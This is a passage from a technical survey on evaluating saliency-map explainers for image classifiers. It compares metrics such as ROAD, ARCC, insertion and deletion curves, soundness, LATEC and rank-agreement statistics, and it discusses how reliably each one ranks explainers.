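In the experiments, ROAD alone also gave low scores to all three trivial maps, which included random noise and a map of almost all ones, so it is enough to detect them. ARCC adds sensitivity to the size of the values. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which makes faint areas much brighter without changing the order of the pixels, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. However, ARCC is a harmonic mean, which makes no sense when ROAD is negative, as it can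 be for a map worse than its own reversal.

One test of the metrics against known answers used networks trained to recognise six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appears on the same range of backgrounds, so the background does not help identify the class, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. The correct map should therefore mark the shape. ARCC correlated best with similarity to this correct map, and Average Drop correlated worst. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as wings and beaks, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally.

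ARCC's lead on the shapes may partly come from its complexity term. Many of the shapes are small, so a compact map is usually closer to the truth there, but a model of natural scenes may use most of the picture.

The same term affects the results for RefineCAM, an explainer from the same paper. RefineCAM multiplies the detailed but noisy map from an early layer by the maps from all the deeper layers. It raised ARCC in 13 of 20 combinations of network and explainer. The score for Grad-CAM++ rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny.

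Some of RefineCAM's gain can't come from a better ranking of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which is a root of the product RefineCAM uses. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the two versions should have practically the same ROAD score. But the product had a higher ARCC for four of the five explainers (for LayerCAM, 0.74 against 0.70). The difference must come from coherency and complexity.

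### Why keeping the score is not enough

An insertion curve rewards a map if the model keeps its prediction when it is given only the map's top pixels. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (NeurIPS 2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues argue that this tests completeness but not soundness. They compare a heat map to a proof that the model assigns a certain label to the image. A good proof system is complete, so it can prove every true statement, and sound, so it can't prove false ones.

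In one of their examples, the network gave a small photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". A program then searched for a mask that would make the network classify it as a frog. With the hidden pixels greyed out, the insertion area for "frog" was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for "bird" with its own mask. All the visible pixels came from the bird photograph, so the evidence for a frog came from the choice of which pixels to hide.

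Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for a map for every label, not just for the predicted one. If f is the model's probability for a label on the full image and g is the insertion area of the map for that label, then, leaving out small thresholds for very unlikely labels,

$$completeness = \min\left(\frac{g}{f}, 1\right), \qquad soundness = \min\left(\frac{f}{g}, 1\right)$$

The score for an image is the worst value over its labels. The researchers compared three masks for a photograph to which the model gave a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". Two came from their own method, which searches for a small set of pixels that supports the label even when a random other photograph fills the rest. These two differ in the strength of a smoothing penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The third came from an earlier network trained to produce masks directly.

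| Mask | Insertion area, "desk" | Insertion area, "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Masking network | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The weakly smoothed mask has the highest ordinary insertion score for the predicted label. But the mask for "desktop computer" made with the same weak smoothing makes the model more than twice as confident in that label as the full photograph does. Strong smoothing slightly reduces completeness and greatly improves soundness. On 1,000 Imagenette images, stronger smoothing likewise lowered the insertion score from 0.80 to 0.74 and raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84.

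Soundness is useful only alongside completeness, because a method can score well by returning the same mask for every label. The masking network does this, so it never produces convincing evidence for a wrong label, and its soundness on Imagenette was 0.84. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method return one mask for all labels, its soundness also rose sharply. Control maps can also score well, and the random map's soundness of 0.69 was higher than that of the weakly smoothed masks.

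A soundness test can penalise a correct map. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, and the model gives nearly all its probability to "elephant". A mask that reveals only the zebra should raise the probability of "zebra" well above its original value, so a correct map for "zebra" would count as unsound. Gupta and colleagues limit their definitions to images with a single label and leave open how to extend them to several labels.

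### The blob in the middle

In the same experiments, a centred Gaussian blob scored 0.74 on insertion for Imagenette, the same as the explainer Gupta and colleagues had designed. They suspected centre bias, because the objects in Imagenette are usually near the middle of the image. To check, they repeated the test with each photograph cropped to one of its four corners instead of its centre.

| Map | Insertion, central crops | Insertion, corner crops | Deletion, central crops | Deletion, corner crops |
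|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Random values | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Masking network | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gupta and colleagues' masks | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The blob's insertion score fell from 0.74 to 0.62, which they take as confirmation of centre bias. But the other scores fell as well, so the blob's lead over the random map shrank only from 0.29 to 0.27, and it still beat gradient times input by a wide margin. Centre bias therefore explains less of the blob's success than the drop in its score suggests.

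One reason may be that the corner crops are not very far off centre. They are 180 pixels across, cut from 256-pixel images, so the middle of the original photograph is only 38 pixels from the middle of the crop in each direction, and a large object still covers both points. Another may be that the blob restores one connected patch, which the model can recognise more easily than scattered pixels. Randomly placed blobs would separate the two effects, because they are just as compact but are not concentrated at the centre.

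Deletion has the opposite weakness. The blob has the worst deletion score in both versions of the test, but the random map beats Gupta and colleagues' explainer in both. They conclude that deletion provides little information on these datasets. A test with the blob as its only control would have missed this problem.

### Tasks with built-in answers

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built tasks in which they controlled what the model had to use. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. Seven rules assign the labels. Simple rules use one object, such as labeling an image 1 if the large box is present. Complex rules use several. In one, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise.

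They then tested the trained network separately on every combination of objects to check that it followed the rule. An explainer succeeded on a combination if more than half of the total importance it assigned fell on the relevant objects.

Under the simple rules, most explainers passed this threshold on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Under the complex rules, only one variant of LRP passed for every combination, and only on one rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so it was impossible to tell from its maps which rule the network had learned.

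Kim and colleagues tested explainers, but their tasks can also test evaluation curves. For example, a model that is always certain might apply the rule "1 if both boxes are present" to an image with both boxes and a letter. Two explainers might both rank the large box first, but only one of them rank the small box second.

| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion AUC | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC |
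|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box, small box, letter | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Large box, letter, small box | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 |

The model needs both boxes, so removing either one changes the answer. Insertion can therefore distinguish the correct order from the wrong one, but deletion can't. The reverse would be true for a rule that requires only one of the boxes.

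A known rule doesn't always determine a correct map. If only the large box is present, the answer is 0 because the small box is missing, and the missing box has no pixels to mark. Kim and colleagues treat such images as having no relevant object.

### Measuring the right answer on the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the correct importances from the trained model instead of assuming that it learned a rule. They follow the design of FunnyBirds, whose training images include birds with missing parts. Removing a wing therefore produces an image of a familiar kind, and the fall in the model's score gives the wing's true importance:

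$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here S_j is a part of the input and x \ S_j is the input without it. They extended the design to three new kinds of data:

- **Black-and-white images.** They turned the birds into silhouettes and kept 47 of the 50 classes, because some had differed only in colour.
- **Time series.** They traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from the centre, for up to 1,251 points.
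- **Tables.** They generated about 4 million rows with three features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of sines of the features exceeds 0.6.

Each explainer's score was the similarity of its output to the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match. For silhouettes, a second score measured how well each map separated important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

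| Explainer | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, separation | Table, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | Not tested |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LORE | Not tested | Not tested | 0.784 |

The explainer LORE derives its importances from rules fitted to examples generated near the input. On the time series, RISE had the highest similarity, 0.522. Kernel SHAP scored only 0.007, probably because it treated every time step as a separate feature.

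The two scores for silhouettes give almost opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. LIME and Kernel SHAP use segments that separate the bird from the background, so they get a high separation score, but they distribute importance badly among the bird's parts. Even with a known answer, evaluators still have to choose how to measure an explainer's distance from it.

Plain gradients score almost perfectly on the tabular data largely because of how the right answer is defined. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one step of 0.01, rather than removing it, and record the change in the output. This is nearly the same as measuring the gradient.

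The labels depend on whether a weighted sum of sines, one for each feature, exceeds 0.6. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and each sine rises from 0 to 1 as its feature does. With feature values of 1, 0.5 and 0.7, the sum is 0.79. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the sum to 0.29 and changes the label, while setting either of the others to zero does not. But the first feature's sine is flat at 1, so lowering that feature by one step hardly changes the sum, and the feature receives less than 2% of the total importance. An explainer that measures contribution would rank this feature first and lose points for it.

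### From artificial tasks to photographs

A common objection to these tests is that an explainer or metric may behave differently on natural images, which have richer textures and more complicated relations between objects. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept this and describe their benchmark as a complement to tests on real applications. Domeniconi and colleagues plan to add more varied objects, backgrounds and occlusion to their shapes.

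Kim and colleagues reply that an artificial task gives a rough upper limit on performance, since an explainer that fails on white boxes is unlikely to succeed on street scenes. They repeated their tests with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the same objects. The worst-case scores fell further, to well below the threshold even for simple rules, and complex rules remained harder.

A poor result on an easy task is a good reason to doubt an explainer, but the best explainer on black backgrounds may not be the best on photographs. For instance, explainers with a black baseline automatically ignore a black background, but not a stadium in the background of a photograph. Rankings of metrics can also change, even between artificial datasets. ARCC did better than ROAD on the shapes but not on FunnyBirds.

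### Explainers trained on the curves

Designers of explainers can also aim for a good score directly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a neural network called AHA to produce heat maps with low deletion areas and high insertion areas. Apart from a small penalty on isolated peaks, its training loss is

$$L = AUC_{deletion} - AUC_{insertion}$$

A curve depends only on the order of the pixels, so slightly raising one pixel's value usually doesn't change it. The gradient is then zero, and training can't improve the map. AHA therefore replaces the sharp ranking with a soft one during training. For example, a region that narrowly misses the top ten counts as partly inside, and raising its value moves it further in. AHA also ranks grid squares rather than single pixels and varies the grid's size and position, which makes it harder for the network to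 exploit artefacts.

Training AHA takes one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with 16 steps per curve, or about 41 million forward passes through the explained model, and must be repeated for each new model. Once trained, AHA needs only 0.016 seconds per map. It can also refine a map by training for three more steps on the image being explained. The table gives results for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. TIS, the strongest competitor, removes patches from the transformer's input and observes the effect.

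| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 0.547 |

A good score is some evidence of faithfulness for an explainer designed without reference to the curves, but for AHA, which is trained on them, it mainly shows that the training worked. If the curves reward something other than faithfulness, such as holes that confuse the model, AHA will tend to learn it, just as Gupta and colleagues' search found a frog in a picture of a bird. The refined scores are even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the refinement optimises the same curves on the same image used in the test.

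AHA's sharp outlines are not strong evidence either, because the explainer contains its own large image network, DINOv3, which can probably locate objects without help from the explained model. A map that follows the edge of an animal may therefore reflect what DINOv3 detects. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality and depend on the fill value.

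They also tested AHA with ROAD, MAS and a segmentation benchmark to show that the gains are not a side effect of the training objective. They report that AHA keeps its advantage on all three. But ROAD is a deletion test with a different fill, and MAS only adds a penalty to the same two curves, so both share much of the training objective. The segmentation benchmark measures plausibility, because it compares maps with object outlines.

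Average Drop is less closely related to the objective because it uses the map's values instead of their order, and TIS beats even the refined version of AHA on this metric. But an uninformative half-value map can also score well on Average Drop. Training AHA to explain a FunnyBirds classifier would be a more independent check, because the importance of each part could be measured on the classifier itself.

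## Whether rankings carry over between datasets, models and metrics

A metric may rank explainers differently from one image to the next, and its average ranking may change with the dataset or model. Two metrics may also disagree about the same explainers on the same images. Testing more images helps with only some of these problems.

### Comparing two rankings of five explainers

Suppose a deletion curve ranks five explainers on two datasets.

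| Explainer | Rank on dataset 1 | Rank on dataset 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RISE | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| LIME | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain gradients | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 8, so Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times (25-1)} = 0.6$$

A rank correlation (ρ) of 0.6 between two rankings of five explainers is weak evidence that they agree, because 21 of the 120 possible orders (17.5%) correlate at least that well with the first ranking. With five explainers, ρ must be at least 0.9 before chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. With 17 explainers, about 0.41 is enough.

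### Ranking explainers image by image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their statistics from psychological testing. They treat each image as a rater who scores all the explainers, and measure how well the raters agree with Krippendorff's α:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the explainer rankings from different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. When the rankings have no ties and there are many images, α is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images, so an α of 0.37 means that this average is about 0.37.

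Tomsett and colleagues trained one small network on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images to compare plain gradients, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and Deep SHAP, with a Sobel edge filter as a control. They computed three scores. Two were versions of AOPC, the average drop in the class probability when they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. The third, the faithfulness correlation, replaces single pixels and correlates the resulting drops with the map's values. The table shows α after 100 pixels for the two AOPC scores.

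| Score | Mean colour, with edge filter | Random colours, with edge filter | Mean colour, explainers only | Random colours, explainers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Every α here is below 0.65, which by a common convention indicates unreliable ratings. The 99.9% confidence interval for the value of 0.37 is narrow, from 0.35 to 0.39. Including the edge filter raises α for the first score because the filter ranks below the explainers on most images. A benchmark can therefore look more consistent just because it includes a method that is clearly worse than the others.

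The two removal orders also gave nearly opposite average rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the mean colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last, with either replacement.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. Edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP also produce negative values, so starting with the lowest values removes pixels that they mark as evidence against the class rather than as irrelevant. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing such evidence could barely raise the score on those images. On the 1,600 images with a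 confidence of 80% or less, these two explainers did better than random removal.

### When a good score belongs to the image

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores of pairs of explainers across images. For AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, the average correlation was 0.47 to 0.67. They treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts the same test. But a high correlation can also mean that the score depends more on the image than on the explainer. For example, if the model's confidence in an image collapses no matter which pixels are removed, every explainer gets a good score on that image.

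The correlations between AOPC scores under the two removal orders support this explanation. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first, so the two scores should be negatively correlated if both measure faithfulness. Instead, the correlation across images was positive for all five maps, from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. SHAP therefore tended to do well on one test for the same images where it did badly on the other.

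Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, so they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. They advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own model and data. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) instead proposes changing how the network is trained to increase α. This may help someone designing a new benchmark, but not someone ranking explanations of an existing network.

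### Eight image datasets

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended these checks to more explainers, metrics and datasets. The journal version by Gevaert and colleagues (2024) covers 17 explainers and 14 metrics, with 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets:

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
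| 28 by 28, grey | MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) | Small convolutional network |
| 32 by 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet20 |
| 224 by 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | ResNet18 |

On MNIST, most explainers significantly beat a random map on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, which uses the same image size and type of network, the Grad-CAM family, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did much worse than the rest. Results on the three datasets of large photographs were more similar to one another.

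The ranking of Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT reversed between ImageNet and MNIST. Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images, so it takes more computation. On ImageNet, it beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost all metrics. Testing only on MNIST would have suggested that the extra computation was wasted. The network changed along with the images across the three datasets, so either could have caused the reversal.

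An explainer can pass a control test on one dataset and fail it on another. When Gevaert and colleagues scrambled the networks' weights, XRAI's maps changed enough to pass on MNIST, where its developers had tested it, but not on other datasets.

On the large photographs, the methods divided mainly by whether their maps were coarse or detailed. The Grad-CAM family, XRAI, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which produce coarse maps, did better on some metrics. Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients (Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines drawn from the training images), which produce detailed maps, did better on others. Adding a few metrics that suit one kind can therefore change which method ranks first in a benchmark that includes both. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two kinds may need different tests.

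### Two kinds of agreement between metrics

Gevaert and colleagues found mostly low correlations between metrics but high correlations between versions of the same metric with different fill values. On ImageNet, deletion with a constant colour correlated at 0.87 with deletion using blur and 0.85 with deletion using random values. For insertion, the correlation between constant and random fills was only 0.54. They conclude that different fills give largely redundant information, and recommend choosing one suitable fill over testing many.

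That advice doesn't follow for a researcher who wants to rank explainers. The correlations compare scores across images for one explainer at a time, and are then averaged over explainers. Two fills can agree perfectly in this sense and still rank the explainers in opposite orders. Here are deletion areas, where lower is better, for two explainers on three images:

| Image | P, black fill | Q, black fill | P, blur | Q, blur |
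|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For each explainer, the images rank in the same order under both fills, so the correlation is 1. But P scores better than Q on every image with black and worse on every image with blur. The high correlations are therefore compatible with the results of Stassin and colleagues, who found that the order of the explainers changed greatly with the fill for single-pixel deletion.

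Gevaert and colleagues found strong correlations between the results of removing the most relevant features first and removing the least relevant first, so they suggest using only one order to save computation. These correlations may not carry over to other settings. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, the choice of order would have determined which explainer ranked first.

### Random removal and trend tests

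On complex data, the average ranking may put random removal first. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this random dominance in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. In their example, which uses a model that detects security flaws in computer code, removing the 20% of words that plain gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72.33%. Removing the 20% that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered it by 72.39%, although the two sets of words were very different. Removing a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%.

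He and colleagues avoid removal by testing whether explanations follow a known trend. In one of their tests, they gradually train a backdoor into a model, so that a small pattern stamped on the input, called a trigger, makes the model predict a chosen class. They save the model at regular intervals. For each saved model, they record the probability P of the chosen class and the share S of the trigger that lies among the explainer's top-ranked features. The explainer's score is the ordinary linear correlation between the two series:

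$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P, S)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_S}$$

where cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. In an example with ResNet18, using the top 10% of features, plain gradients had a correlation of 0.979 and LIME had 0.607.

All ten explainers seemed to fail the removal tests on complex data, but some did well on the trend tests, including Integrated Gradients and a version of it with squared, smoothed gradients. He et al. also report that the complexity of the data affected faithfulness more than the complexity of the model did, and that the explainers' settings mattered a lot. The effect of data complexity fits the finding by Gevaert et al. that results on handwritten digits are a poor guide to results on photographs.

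However, a high correlation doesn't show that an explainer found the trigger. If the probability of the chosen class rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, an explainer that covers 5%, 10% and 15% of the trigger gets a correlation of 1, although its last map misses 85% of the trigger. One that covers 60%, 90% and 95% gets only 0.92. The test also requires further training, so it takes more compute than a deletion curve. A backdoor pattern may also be easier to find than the evidence a model uses in ordinary photographs.

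### LATEC

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* introduces LATEC, the largest of these comparisons. LATEC applies 17 explainers and 20 metrics to photographs and scans, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object's shape as a set of points in space. Each kind of data has three datasets and three network architectures, two convolutional and one transformer. Some explainers work only on certain networks, which leaves 7,560 combinations. The 378,000 published scores amount to 50 per combination.

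Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure map complexity. To see whether metrics of the same family agree, the benchmark's developers looked at the ranks each explainer received. Random ranks from 1 to 17 have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{17^2-1}{12}} \approx 4.9$$

They used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than this. On image data, the ranks of Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and Deep SHAP did so in a large majority of cases, but those of occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT did so in only about 27%. At the 10% significance threshold used here, about 10% of cases would pass by chance.

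Part of this pattern may come from where the explainers rank. An explainer that is nearly always first or last can't vary in rank as much as one in the middle. Kernel SHAP did badly on images and Expected Gradients did well, so metrics may rank the same explainers best and worst but still be of little help in choosing between the others.

The amount of disagreement hardly depended on the dataset or architecture, and rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures for the same kind of data. Gevaert and colleagues did find rankings that reversed between datasets, but the largest reversals involved tiny images such as handwritten digits, and they found fewer differences among datasets of large photographs. The LATEC paper likewise limits its claim to datasets with similar dimensions and characteristics.

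The two exceptions for architectures were the Grad-CAM family and LRP. The Grad-CAM family's rank varied between networks, probably because these explainers depend on what the last layers represent. LRP's rank differed between convolutional networks and transformers, partly because it needs different rules for each.

Rankings carried over much less well between kinds of data. LIME and Kernel SHAP were less faithful on images and volumes than on point clouds, and the Grad-CAM family did better on images than on volumes. On images, explainers that use a transformer's attention weights ranked either very high or very low, depending on the faithfulness metric.

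Explanations may differ between architectures even when the ranking of explainers stays the same. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for small image regions that preserve a network's output and found that different architectures often rely on different regions, even when the regions preserve the output about equally well. A researcher who chooses an explainer using one network therefore still has to compute new maps for another.

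### Ranking by many metrics

LATEC's developers object to the common practice of averaging the scores of a few metrics. Suppose Explainer A scores 0.60, 0.70 and 0.10 on three metrics and Explainer B scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. B has the higher average (0.67 against 0.47), although A wins on two of the three. If the third metric simply spreads its scores more widely, it decides the result by itself. The developers recommend a different procedure:

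1. Include as many relevant metrics as possible, and standardise their scores.
2. For each metric, take the explainer's median score on each combination of dataset and model, and average these medians.
3. Rank the explainers separately by each metric.
4. Report each explainer's mean and median rank together with the standard deviation, which shows how much the metrics disagree.

Expected Gradients was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness under this procedure, and the developers suggest starting with it. No explainer did well on every family of metrics and every kind of data. Related explainers can also differ widely, as the three based on Shapley values did.

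Reporting the standard deviation clearly helps, because an explainer with an average rank of 9 could be near the middle on every metric or first on some and seventeenth on others. The mean rank still depends on which metrics are in the benchmark. At least six of the eleven faithfulness metrics remove or restore features in order of importance. If these tests share an error, for example in how the model responds to scattered holes, adding more of them counts that error several times. Ranks also hide the size of a difference, so a negligible lead counts as much as a large one.

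### One name for different claims

Averaging ranks across metrics assumes that the metrics are meant to measure the same thing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that faithfulness metrics all require an explanation to be accurate about the model, but test different claims. For example, a heat map that highlights a dog's ear could mean that the prediction depends on the ear, that the ear alone is enough for the prediction, or that changing the ear will lower the score by a certain amount.

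They write many of the existing metrics in one form:

$$Faith(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here e is the explanation, s is the model's score, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs ω to compare with the original, the rule ℓ determines what counts as a good response to each, and 𝒜 combines the results, usually by averaging. Five of their eight examples show how these choices differ.

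| Metric | Altered input | Good response | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x with a random change | The drop matches the one predicted from the map's values | Size of the effects |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the chosen features | A large drop, s(x) − s(x′) | Dependence on the features |
| AOPC | x without the top-ranked features, for several numbers of features | A large drop, s(x) − s(x′) | Dependence, including the order |
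| Sufficiency | Only the chosen features | A high score, s(x′) | Whether the features are enough |
| Insertion AUC | Only the top-ranked features, for several numbers of features | A high score, s(x′) | Whether the features are enough, including the order |

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute such conflicts to different choices about what to measure, rather than to errors in measuring the same quantity, so more accurate measurement would not resolve them.

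They recommend choosing a metric according to how people will use the explanation, and reporting and justifying the choices behind it. They apply this to loan refusals in the United States, where the law requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the effect of interacting factors among those factors.

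In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method gives the two interacting factors 2 points each, so a notice listing the top two reasons would cite late payments and recent applications. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the score by 4. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record. The Shapley ranking is therefore better suited to dividing responsibility for the score than to finding the most useful correction.

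### Testing the argument on insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion can be tested in the same way, using an example in which the fill causes no problems. Suppose a photograph contains two goldfish and a bowl. Showing either fish raises the probability of "goldfish" by 0.6, and showing the second adds nothing. The bowl adds 0.3 whether or not a fish is visible. The photograph scores 0.9 with all three objects visible and 0 with all three removed.

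| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion AUC | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, fish 1, fish 2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Fish 1, bowl, fish 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.65 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 |

Deletion ranks the first order higher, because removing the bowl lowers the probability at once while removing one fish does not. Insertion ranks the second order higher, because one fish is better evidence than the bowl when nothing else is visible. The scores are exact, so repeating the test or adding similar photographs would not resolve the conflict. The example supports Shanklin and colleagues' argument, and averaging the two ranks would hide a real difference in what deletion and insertion measure.

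Shanklin and colleagues' account explains only part of the disagreement found in experiments. When Tomsett and colleagues changed the fill from the mean colour to random colours, the top-ranked explainer changed, although both tests still removed the most relevant pixels. One likely cause is that filling the pixels along an edge with the mean colour leaves the edge visible, so the test fails to remove that information. A better fill could reduce this problem. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of fill may be part of what is being measured in one setting and a source of error in another.

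A researcher can partly separate the effects of the model from those of the measurement by changing one thing at a time. If deletion and insertion disagree under every reasonable fill, redundant or interacting evidence is a plausible cause. If the deletion ranking changes with the fill, the researcher should doubt the measurement before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Significance and the number of images

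A low α doesn't make an average ranking unstable, because averaging over many images cancels much of the variation between them. The Spearman–Brown formula, also from psychological testing, estimates how strongly the average rankings from two separate sets of n images would correlate:

$$R_n = \frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

Applied to three of the α values that Tomsett and colleagues found for their four explainers, it gives the following numbers of images.

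| Score and fill | α | Images for a correlation of 0.95 | Images for a correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, mean colour | 0.37 | 33 | 169 |
| AOPC, random colours | 0.13 | 128 | 663 |
| Faithfulness correlation, mean colour | 0.04 | 456 | 2,376 |

These are rough estimates for images from the same dataset, explained on the same network. A few hundred images may be enough for a stable average ranking even when α is far below 0.65. But that ranking would be a poor guide to which explainer is best for one photograph, which matters more to someone who has to explain a single decision.

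Telling two closely matched explainers apart takes more images than establishing the overall ranking. Gevaert and colleagues report the share of images on which one explainer beats the other, which they call the probability of superiority. If the true share is 70%, a simple test that counts wins needs about 47 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. It needs about 194 images for a share of 60% and about 783 for 55%. Their 256 images per dataset are therefore enough to detect moderate differences but not small ones.

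Comparing many explainers also produces false discoveries. Seventeen explainers form 136 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about seven pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Correcting for all 136 pairs would raise the number of images needed for a 60% share from 194 to about 480.

Gevaert and colleagues apply this correction when they compare each explainer with a random map, and they report the size of each difference as well as its significance. In a worked example of choosing an explainer on ImageNet, they first ran every metric on 64 images, dropped those with an α below 0.3, and kept only one from each group of strongly correlated metrics. They then used 256 images for the full comparison. Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly on most metrics, and neither was consistently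 better on the rest, so they chose Grad-CAM, which takes much less computation. Grad-CAM and Deep SHAP differed significantly on many metrics, but which one scored better depended on the metric. They suggest showing both maps, or only Grad-CAM's if computing time is short.

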